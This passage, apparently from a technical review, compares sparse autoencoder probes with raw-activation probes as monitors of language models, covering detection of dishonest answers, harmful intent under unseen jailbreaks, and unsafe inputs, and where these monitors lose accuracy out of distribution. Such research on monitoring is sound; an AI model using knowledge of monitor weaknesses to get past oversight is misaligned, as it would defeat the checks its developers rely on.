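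Predicting a cause from its effect is different because unlabelled examples may help. When someone writes the digit 7, for example, the intention to write a 7 produces the image. The distribution of images then depends on both which digits people write and how they write them, so unlabelled images can contain clues about which digit each one shows. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) describes improvement from unlabelled data in this direction only as possible in principle.

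Schölkopf and colleagues checked their prediction against published results. Adding unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven regression datasets where the target was a cause of some inputs (p = 0.016), but made no significant difference on the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65). They sorted the datasets into these groups by their own judgement, but did so before analysing the results.

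Monitoring seems to be a task where unlabelled data may help. A user's harmful intent shapes the request, which determines the activations, so a probe for intent predicts a cause from its effect. If the label is instead an annotator's verdict on the text, the text causes both the activations and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues also group this case with those where unlabelled data may help. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from SAEs, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

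### A handful of positive examples

The Gaussian example suggests that SAE probes should be most likely to beat probes on raw activations when labels are scarcest. A company may have thousands of examples of an AI system behaving well but only a few of it deceiving someone. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation by training probes with one to ten positive examples on two tasks, detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B.

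Their main question was whether to use all the negative examples or only as many as there were positives. For the five probes with the highest AUC, using all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains shrank to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on dishonesty.

The difference-of-means probe gives a simple reason for this pattern. If each coordinate has unit variance within each class, the difference between the class averages of five positive and five negative examples has an error variance of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 per coordinate. With 1,750 negatives, the variance falls to 1/5 + 1/1750 ≈ 0.2, the same as with ten examples of each class. Adding negatives therefore reduces the error by at most as much as doubling both classes, and this reduction matters more with five positives than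 with 100. The negatives can also show which directions vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

These gains are averages over a mixed group of probes, so they don't show whether SAE latents or raw activations work better. The probes' settings also make the two hard to compare. The SAE probes used Kantamneni and colleagues' method, including its L1 penalty, but with 1,024 latents. The linear probes used all the raw coordinates and an L2 penalty. In the main experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed both penalties at the same nominal strength, because a company with three positive examples can't spare any for tuning. But the same nominal strength can be too strong for one input and too weak for the other. They tuned the penalties in additional experiments, using a separate pool of labelled data.

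SAE probes and linear probes did respond differently to extra spam emails that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the few real ones. SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positives, while linear probes levelled off. Extra examples, even repetitive ones, may help an SAE probe more because it must pick out a few relevant latents. On average over the best probes, doubling the positives with synthetic examples worked about as well as doubling them with real ones, but larger amounts of synthetic data made performance worse.

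The choice of SAE also mattered. An SAE with 262,000 latents, of which 259 were typically active, did worse than one with 16,384 latents and 408 active. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and their gains did not clearly carry over to text messages. The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues give a better direct comparison at different numbers of labels.

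### Detection without unsafe examples

Chen and colleagues used no unsafe examples. Their detectors learn the distribution of safe activations and flag new activations that are unusual, so they could catch a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet. Their performance depends heavily on how well they model that distribution, which is where an SAE might help most.

Their method rests on what they call local sparsity, meaning that similar inputs tend to activate the same small set of latents. The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

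1. Train an SAE on the activations of safe inputs, and compute the latents of about 206,000 safe examples.
2. Group the examples into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each example with the nearest cluster centre.
3. Find the latents that are active most often across all the safe examples, typically 1–2% of them, and ignore the rest.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster centre, and add up the absolute differences between the input's remaining latents and that centre's. A large total triggers an alarm.

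The other detector learns a separate selection of latents for each cluster, along with small adjustments to the SAE. It raises an alarm when the adjusted SAE reconstructs the activation poorly.

Chen and colleagues measured the SAE's contribution by running an existing detector, CVDD, on the SAE's latents instead of raw activations. CVDD scores inputs by their distance from cluster centres. With the latents, its mean AUC over five language models rose from 0.692 to 0.806 in tests covering harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks.

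| Detector | Input | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Raw activations | 0.692 |
| CVDD | SAE latents | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 |
| Frequent latents only | SAE latents | 0.904 |
| Learned selection per cluster | SAE latents | 0.909 |

The SAE clearly helped CVDD, but CVDD on raw activations was a weak baseline. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average safe one after allowing for how much safe activations vary in each direction, is a decades-old method that reached 0.893 without an SAE. The best SAE detector was only 0.006 ahead of a Gaussian mixture, which models the raw activations as a combination of several Gaussian distributions. Modelling the variance of the raw activations properly therefore gives most of the improvement over CVDD.

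The results also give mixed support to the idea of local sparsity. Choosing the most frequent latents separately for each cluster fits the idea more closely than making one selection for all clusters, but it lowered the mean AUC to 0.790. Restricting the latents raised the AUC by 0.119 and 0.090 on the two largest of the five models, but made almost no difference on two others.

All of these detectors did much worse than a linear probe trained on raw activations with unsafe labels, which had an AUC between 0.972 and 0.993 on the same models. The gap was wider at a threshold that a company might use. When 5% of safe inputs triggered a false alarm, the linear probe caught between 90% and 96% of unsafe inputs, while the frequent-latents detector caught between 26% and 68%.

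Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on how many safe examples their simpler detector needs. It compares the detector fitted on n examples with the ideal version fitted on unlimited ones, using the same alarm threshold and treating the SAE as given. With high probability, the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

η + L(ρ + C√(s/(nπ)))

Here s is the largest number of selected latents that vary within any one cluster, and π is the share of examples in the smallest cluster. C depends mainly on how spread out the clusters are, and L on how many safe inputs score close to the threshold. η and ρ are the errors from placing the clusters imperfectly. If both are small, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to s, which is at most a few hundred, not to the SAE's total of 16,384 latents.

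The total number of latents, D, matters only for finding the most frequent ones. For that, the proof requires

n ≥ (8/γ²) ln(4D/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and γ is the difference in frequency between the last latent selected and the first one left out. Going from 16,384 latents to a million raises this requirement by less than a third when δ is 0.05. The constant is large, however. If the detector keeps 200 latents, the average difference between neighbours in the ranking cannot exceed 0.005, and a γ of that size requires about 4.5 million safe examples, over 20 times as many as the researchers had. The bound explains why the method need not fail in high dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee the measured results. Nor does it cover unsafe inputs, which the detector can catch only if the selected latents respond to them.

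A detector of unusual inputs also flags unfamiliar harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of harmless text to the test, the AUC of the frequent-latents detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, below chance for three of the six models tested. They then used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data to rescale and shift the scores in each cluster. This raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the detector with learned selections beat the supervised probe on all six models. But this calibration gave the detector labelled examples from the new sources, which were absent from the original training data. A fairer comparison would retrain the raw-activation probe with the same extra examples.

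## How do SAE probes compare with raw-activation probes across many tasks?

SAE probes do no better on average than raw-activation probes, and often do slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets and found no average benefit from SAEs, whether labels were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One reason may be that SAEs often miss true features, as they do in simulations where researchers know what those features are.

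### The datasets and the competing probes

Each dataset asks a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are factual, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

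The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers chose that layer because raw-activation probes did best there. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations and tried ten settings of each:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty;
- logistic regression on the leading principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples;
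- XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees;
- a neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

For the SAE probes, the researchers used only logistic regression on the latents with the largest differences in average, as described earlier. They tested six versions, keeping either 16 or 128 latents from each of three SAEs (with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents). They chose these settings after preliminary tests, in which probes improved when the SAE had more latents active at once and when the classifier could use more of them, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. This is what one would expect if sparsity discards useful information. The researchers acknowledge that they used test scores in these preliminary tests, a small leak that should favour the SAE probes if it matters.

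Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that latents differ in scale, so the selection rule can pick a latent with large values that shows a big difference in averages but separates the labels poorly. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results from a normalised rule when keeping fewer than 32 latents, but saw no need for it with more. The 16-latent probes may therefore be slightly weaker than they could have been.

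### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who already has good probes would gain from adding SAE probes. They call their test the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method that the practitioner could use. For each dataset, they followed these steps:

1. Train all five baselines and score them on validation data, which are labelled examples held out from training.
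2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the options, pick again by validation AUC, and record the new winner's test AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

A positive difference means SAE probes helped. The method is chosen without using the test data, just as a company has to choose a monitor without knowing its accuracy on future requests.

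Picking the winner by test AUC instead would make almost any new method look useful. Suppose five baselines and six SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.80. With 100 test examples, each measured AUC is typically off by about 0.04. If these errors are independent, the highest of the five baseline scores will average about 0.847, and the highest of all eleven scores about 0.863. The SAE probes seem to add about 0.017, although they are no better than the baselines. If the winner is chosen on validation data, its test AUC averages 0.80 with or without the SAE probes. In practice, the probes are scored on the same test examples, so their errors are correlated, which shrinks the false gain but doesn't remove it.

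The researchers had made this mistake themselves. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes their early excitement when SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation AUC, they could no longer reliably tell which probe would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

Adding a probe to the options can also lower test performance when the choice is made on validation data. Suppose the best baseline has a true AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.88, and each validation score is typically off by 0.03. The SAE probe will then score higher on validation about 32% of the time, lowering the expected test AUC to 0.894. Six SAE probes have more chances than one to score highest by luck, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that this may put SAEs at a disadvantage. They therefore also compared the best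 SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe still did worse on average in every regime.

### Results in five regimes

The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than raw-activation probes when data is plentiful and balanced, since a raw-activation probe then has enough labels to find the right weights. They designed the other four regimes to be hard for raw-activation probes.

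| Regime | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Quiver | Slight fall with SAEs |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No improvement |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No improvement |
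| Covariate shift | Language, names or difficulty of the test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets. On the others, the best probe was the same baseline as before, so only these 14 can change the average. The slight fall in the average therefore means that these 14 SAE probes did slightly worse on the test data, on average, than the baselines they replaced.

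A transformation that loses information has the best chance of outperforming a raw-activation probe when training data is scarce, as in the earlier example with Gaussian classes. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training sizes and found no meaningful average improvement at any of them.

Validation scores are unreliable for choosing a method with so few examples, because many methods score perfectly. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so the practitioner in their test mostly used SAE probes on the smallest training sets. This rule would have helped reveal a large advantage for SAE probes with few labels, if there were one. The advantage in the Gaussian example depended on good coordinates and on noise spread evenly over all 4,096 directions. At least one of those conditions probably fails for real activations and SAEs, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

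With unbalanced classes, SAE probes did best on validation data more often when the imbalance was extreme, but the average test AUC again did not improve. With label noise, the validation labels were as unreliable as the training labels, so they could not be used to choose fairly between probes. The researchers instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but not on average.

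Raw-activation probes generally did better than SAE probes under covariate shift, a form of out-of-distribution testing. For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained the probes on the usual texts and tested them on 300 altered ones. They changed the language in three tasks. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of the grammar and logical implication tests.

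This comparison may exaggerate the weakness of SAEs. The researchers chose their SAE because written descriptions of its latents were available. It had about 131,000 latents, of which 114 were typically active, but SAEs with more active latents had done better in the researchers' preliminary tests.

They also tested whether the SAE probes had failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest differences, had OpenAI's o1 model rank their descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 for the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task, but didn't help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The main problem was that the relevant latents did not generalize to the altered texts. For example, the living-room latent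 did not respond to French. A latent described as responding to scientific equipment, which o1 ranked least relevant, had a slightly higher AUC on the French texts (0.65) than the living-room latent (0.64).

The researchers repeated every regime except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, and again found no average benefit from SAE probes. SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma. The Llama SAE had only 55 latents active at a time, so it may have been a weak example of an SAE.

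### Using every token instead of the last one

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on dangerous-biology requests. One difference is that they used every token of a request, taking each latent's highest value across the tokens (max-pooling). They made the baseline by max-pooling each coordinate of the raw activations.

Max-pooling suits latents better than raw coordinates. A latent's highest value shows how strongly its feature appeared anywhere in the text. A raw coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, and its lowest values can matter as much as its highest. If two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), max-pooling gives (3, 4), which matches neither token and drops both negative values. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooling raw activations works poorly.

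They built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns two vectors, q and v. The vector v gives each token a score, and q determines how much that score counts:

score = α₁(v·x₁) + α₂(v·x₂) + … + αₜ(v·xₜ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of token i. The weights αᵢ are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for tokens with a higher q·xᵢ, so the probe can learn to put most of the weight on the few tokens that matter.

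On a random sample of datasets, the share on which SAE probes won was:

| SAE probes | Raw-activation baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Max-pooled or last token | Attention or last token | 8.7% |

The last row uses validation data to choose between the two versions on each side. More than half of the apparent gain from pooling disappeared once the baseline could also use every token. However, this change may reflect only about five datasets, because the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The paper describes a sample of 60. Pooled SAE probes still won more often than last-token SAE probes had.

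Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled over tokens, gave the classifier all the latents, and set each latent to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the baselines in that study used only one token. Converting latents to 1 or 0 made SAE probes worse in their own pooled tests.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of SAE research, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. The studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifiers and baselines, so the positive and negative results do not necessarily contradict each other. The attention-probe experiment shows that changing the baseline can change the result within a single study.

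### Would a perfect SAE have won?

A commenter on the blog post objected that the study used one layer for every task. A model may represent some concept with a few clear features at layer 10 but only indirectly at layer 20. A raw-activation probe at layer 20 can still combine many coordinates that are weakly related to the concept, while an SAE probe limited to a few latents will lose more performance. The commenter suggested adding every method at several layers to the quiver. The reply said that using one layer favours the baselines somewhat but probably didn't make a big difference. The main study does not settle this, because it chose the layer using only the baselines' performance.

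The commenter also imagined an ideal SAE with no reconstruction error and one latent for every feature the model uses. Probes on even this SAE might do worse than raw-activation probes, because some labels don't correspond to any single feature. For example, Gemma may have no feature for "the second half of this text follows logically from the first", and the label might depend on hundreds of features that each contribute a little. A probe on 16 or 128 latents would miss most of them, while a raw-activation probe could use them all.

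Some evidence supports this objection. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probe performance rose with the number of latents on almost all datasets, usually smoothly, up to the largest number they plotted, 512. Vafaii and colleagues tested SAEs on the same 113 tasks with Gemma-2-2B. With one of their SAEs, probes had a mean AUC of 0.79 using only the best latent and 0.86 using five. If every label matched one latent, adding four more would make little difference.

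The reply concedes that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only to discover unknown features, but says they are bad news for practical uses because they fit the idea that SAEs capture the model's own concepts instead of the ones people want to detect. The paper also acknowledges that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

That is plausible even when a label matches a single ReLU latent, because a linear probe can learn the same flat boundary. The SAE can then help only by letting its probe find that boundary with fewer labels. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove exactly when one such latent can separate a concept's examples from all others, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce that latent.

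### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so when an SAE fails there, it may have missed them, or the model may have no such features. Simulated activations separate these possibilities because their features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds each 768-coordinate activation by adding together about 34 active features from a list of 16,384, each with its own direction.

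The simulated features are more realistic than those in most earlier simulations. Some are common and many are rare, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, so "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and sibling features such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other. Every feature is still a direction that adds linearly to the others, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

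The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAE design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes on the raw activations reached 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. If a feature were present in 10,000 of a million examples, a probe with that precision and recall would find 9,680 of them and wrongly flag about 200 others.

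This comparison puts SAEs at a greater disadvantage than the one with 113 datasets. The researchers trained each linear probe with labels for its feature, from a sample of two million activations, and tuned its threshold to maximise F1. They tested each SAE latent alone and counted any value above zero as a detection. A classifier trained on several latents might close part of the gap. The result therefore measures how closely single latents match features, not which probe is better with 20 labels.

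The simulation does add to the earlier discussion of superposition. With all constants set to one, as before, the worst-case formula of Garg and colleagues implies that a linear decoder needs about 2,000 dimensions when 34 of 16,384 features are active. The linear probes here had only 768 dimensions but reached a mean AUC of 0.9999, so interference did little harm on these simulated data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, since the activations did contain the features. One cause is that the SAEs were small, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The researchers chose this size because they believe that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE that is too small can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that often occur together into one latent. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered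 precision, and no setting made both high.

Better reconstruction did not mean better detectors. Matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had a poor F1. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved further while its F1 fell, because it relied on accidental overlaps between directions. This is a reason for caution about Vompa's favourable result for matching pursuit, since that result measured only text prediction.

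### Trained SAEs against random ones

If an SAE learns which directions matter from unlabelled text, its latents should predict labels much better than random latents do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping parts of an SAE at or near random values and training the rest. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed random. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder.

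On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using the best single latent for each concept had a mean accuracy of 0.72 with a fully trained SAE and 0.69 with the best partly random SAE. Guessing gives 0.50. The concepts included people's professions, the sentiment of reviews, and programming languages. The table shows the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with classifiers that use one or five latents.

| Model and layer | Latents used | Fully trained | Best partly random SAE | Random encoder |
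|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 5 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 1 | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 1 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 5 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.798 |

The trained SAE has the highest score in every row, and its advantage with one latent was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons across all of Korznikov and colleagues' designs. Their description of the random versions as matching the trained SAEs is therefore too strong for probing. Taking the best of several random versions after seeing the scores also inflates the random result, just as picking winners on test data does.

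The random-encoder column is the most informative for SAE probes, because a probe uses only the encoder, and in the versions with a random decoder the encoder still learned from unlabelled text. Fully trained SAEs beat those with a random encoder by 5 to 8 percentage points when the probe used one latent, and by 8 to 12 when it used five. Training on unlabelled text therefore helps an SAE find useful directions, but probes on SAEs with a random encoder already achieve most of the accuracy above chance.

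Korznikov and colleagues attribute the random latents' strong scores partly to their number. Each SAE has at least 73,728 latents, so some will correlate with any given concept by chance. Chance alignment can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions the best of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any particular direction. Random latents probably do well because real activations vary mainly in far fewer than 2,304 directions, which makes a useful match much more likely. This concentration of variation would also help a raw-activation probe learn from few labels.

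They also ran a simulation with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Monitors are often used to detect something rare, so this bias towards common features could be a serious handicap. But the top-k design's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its random versions were again competitive.

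The two groups found different designs to be best. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of their list of latents, had the highest F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst, and plain top-k SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested, matched them best. The groups also used different training settings and scores, so neither result is a reliable guide to choosing an SAE.

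### Have newer SAEs changed the result?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The designs had improved at rebuilding activations with a given number of latents, and the researchers conclude in a blog post that this progress did not carry over to probing.

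A later attempt had a similar outcome. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) added a learned linear transformation before the SAE and used the same directions for encoding and decoding. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, this design beat both earlier SAEs and raw activations when the classifier could use only a few inputs. That limit favors SAEs, because superposition spreads a concept over many raw coordinates. On the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains over other SAEs were marginal. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the original study's objections. Marginal gains over other SAEs only weakly support that claim, since the objection was that SAE probes do not beat good probes on raw activations.

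## How do the two compare when monitoring for harm, deception and personal data?

Monitoring studies have produced mixed results for SAE probes. Raw-activation probes did better in Google DeepMind's test for harmful intent and, by second-hand accounts, in Apollo Research's test for deception. SAE probes did better in OpenAI's study of content moderation and in Goodfire's detector of personal data. OpenAI's result may be mostly because the SAE probe used every token while the raw-activation probe used only the last one. That difference can't explain Goodfire's result, which is the best evidence that SAE probes can do better in practice. The monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic described in January 2026 use raw activations.

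### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team say they expected SAE probes to have an advantage on out-of-distribution data. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns that predict the label only in the training data.

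The researchers labeled each request as harmful or harmless, regardless of whether the model complied. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also placed harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in that text.

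The out-of-distribution test used other collections of requests, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and two new harmless tasks (repeating a text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words). The training set had 4,046 examples and this test had 3,850.

A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUC of 1.0 on new examples from the training distribution and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new examples from the same distribution, but it did worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The post is inconsistent about the size of this gap, describing the performance as "distinctly worse" in its summary but the remaining gap as small with five or more latents in its results section.

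The raw-activation probe left almost no room for improvement, so this test could show that SAE probes were worse but hardly that they were better. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the two training collections, which may have helped the raw-activation probe too. Still, the results contradict their prediction, because the raw-activation probe generalised almost perfectly even though it could have learned accidental patterns.

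Part of the SAEs' shortfall came from their original training data, which was ordinary text formatted as users' messages. Further training on real chat conversations closed about half the gap. Training a new SAE on chats alone, or adding the probe's training requests to the SAE's data, did not significantly improve the results further.

### Probing the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few latents or because the SAE has lost something. To check for losses, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, x̂. If dᵢ is the decoder's direction for latent zᵢ, a linear probe with weights w has the score

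w·x̂ = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + a constant

This is a weighted sum of all the latents, so the probe isn't limited to 20 of them. Compared with a probe on the raw activations, it lost this much AUC:

| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUC was at least 16 times as large out of distribution as on new data similar to the training data. The AUC on raw activations was about 0.999, so losing 0.048 means the probe ranks about one harmful–harmless pair in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. A developer who tested the SAE only on familiar data would have missed almost all of this loss.

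The loss reflects the different weights the probe learns as well as any information discarded. Suppose two coordinates separate harmful from harmless requests in the training data, each with class means at +3 and −3 and noise of variance 1. One carries the true signal and the other an accidental pattern. A difference-of-means probe gives them equal weight. If the second coordinate contains only noise in the out-of-distribution test, the probe still classifies 98% of requests correctly.

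If the SAE halves the true signal but not its noise, accuracy on familiar data stays above 99.9%. But the probe weights the accidental pattern twice as heavily as the signal, and its out-of-distribution accuracy falls to 75%. A probe that used only the signal would reach 93% on the same reconstructions, so most of the drop comes from the probe's weights. For a real SAE, training a second probe on labelled out-of-distribution examples would help separate the effect of the weights from the loss of signal.

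### Is probing a fair test of SAEs?

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or may lack some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the true signal, so limiting the number of latents does not favour the signal. They guess that several of these are true at once.

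Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating the result as evidence against SAEs. He wrote that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the problem affects interpretability in general and would remain with better SAEs.

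Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind about SAEs. They had also failed at several other practical tasks, researchers kept finding defects in them, and their few successes seemed niche. He defended the test on the grounds that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAE probes can't. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but to him a large gap meant that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs are poor.

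A perfect SAE would reconstruct every activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstructions would do as well as one on the raw activations. The out-of-distribution loss of 0.04 to 0.05 when probing reconstructions is therefore evidence of a defect in these particular SAEs. Marks's main point still stands, because it is about sparse probes, and the loss doesn't show how a sparse probe on a perfect SAE would have performed.

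Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents the probe may use, based on their understanding of those latents. In a similar test in the 113-dataset study, a language model dropped the least relevant latents. This recovered only a small part of the performance lost on altered texts, though a careful person might choose better.

### Reading every token

Anthropic and OpenAI both found that SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations in some tests. In both studies, the SAE probes that did better used latents max-pooled over all the tokens of a text.

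Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first of these comparisons in 2024, using probes to detect dangerous biology requests, and asked readers to treat it as preliminary. They trained the probes on synthetic requests, then tested them on other synthetic requests and on requests written by people. Max-pooled SAE probes did slightly better than raw-activation probes on the synthetic sets. On the human-written set, raw-activation probes did slightly better in a test with Claude 3 Sonnet, and last-token probes beat max-pooled ones.

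The SAE probe's largest advantage was on requests that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to encodings such as base64. Its AUC on these requests was 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. The SAE probe did generalize better out of distribution, but the SAE had been trained on data that was 90% biology, and the raw-activation probe had no comparable training on unlabelled biology text.

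In a 2025 OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations. The researchers therefore recommend SAE probes to companies that can afford to train an SAE but not to run the language model again for every request.

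The SAE probe has more input in this comparison because its latents are max-pooled over all the tokens. They can therefore hold information that the last activation lacks without violating the data processing inequality. The results on film reviews fit this explanation. The researchers think the last token already carries most of the signal there, and the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes when labels were few.

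Tillman and Mossing tried giving the raw-activation probe every token, but it did worse both when they max-pooled the raw coordinates and when they averaged the activations after scaling them to equal length. Neither method is a strong baseline, though. In the 113-dataset study, a probe that learned which tokens to attend to removed more than half of a similar SAE advantage.

Sparsity also turned out not to matter much. Max-pooled pre-activations, the encoder's weighted sums before the threshold sets most of them to zero, worked as well as max-pooled latents. Leaving out the constants, a probe on them has the score

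score = c₁ max(w₁·x₁, w₁·x₂, …) + c₂ max(w₂·x₁, w₂·x₂, …) + …

where xₜ is the activation at token t, the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on are rows of the SAE's encoder, and the c's are the probe's weights. Each term finds the token that best matches one direction. The SAE's contribution is therefore a set of useful directions learned from unlabelled text. A probe could also learn such directions from labels, as one of Google DeepMind's does.

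The SAE probes' advantage was less reliable out of distribution. The researchers trained harassment and violence probes on English and tested them on other languages, then trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse out of distribution than raw-activation probes that scored the same on familiar data. The main losses came from the change of language. The test sets were small, with 149 examples of harassment and 222 of violence before the researchers split them. For an AUC near 0.9, 149 positive examples give a standard error of nearly 0.02.

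### Asking the model a question first

Tillman and Mossing had most success with few labels by using what they call prompted probing, which works in three steps:

1. Put the text to be checked into a new prompt, followed by a question such as whether it contains violence.
2. Run the language model on this prompt.
3. Train a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.

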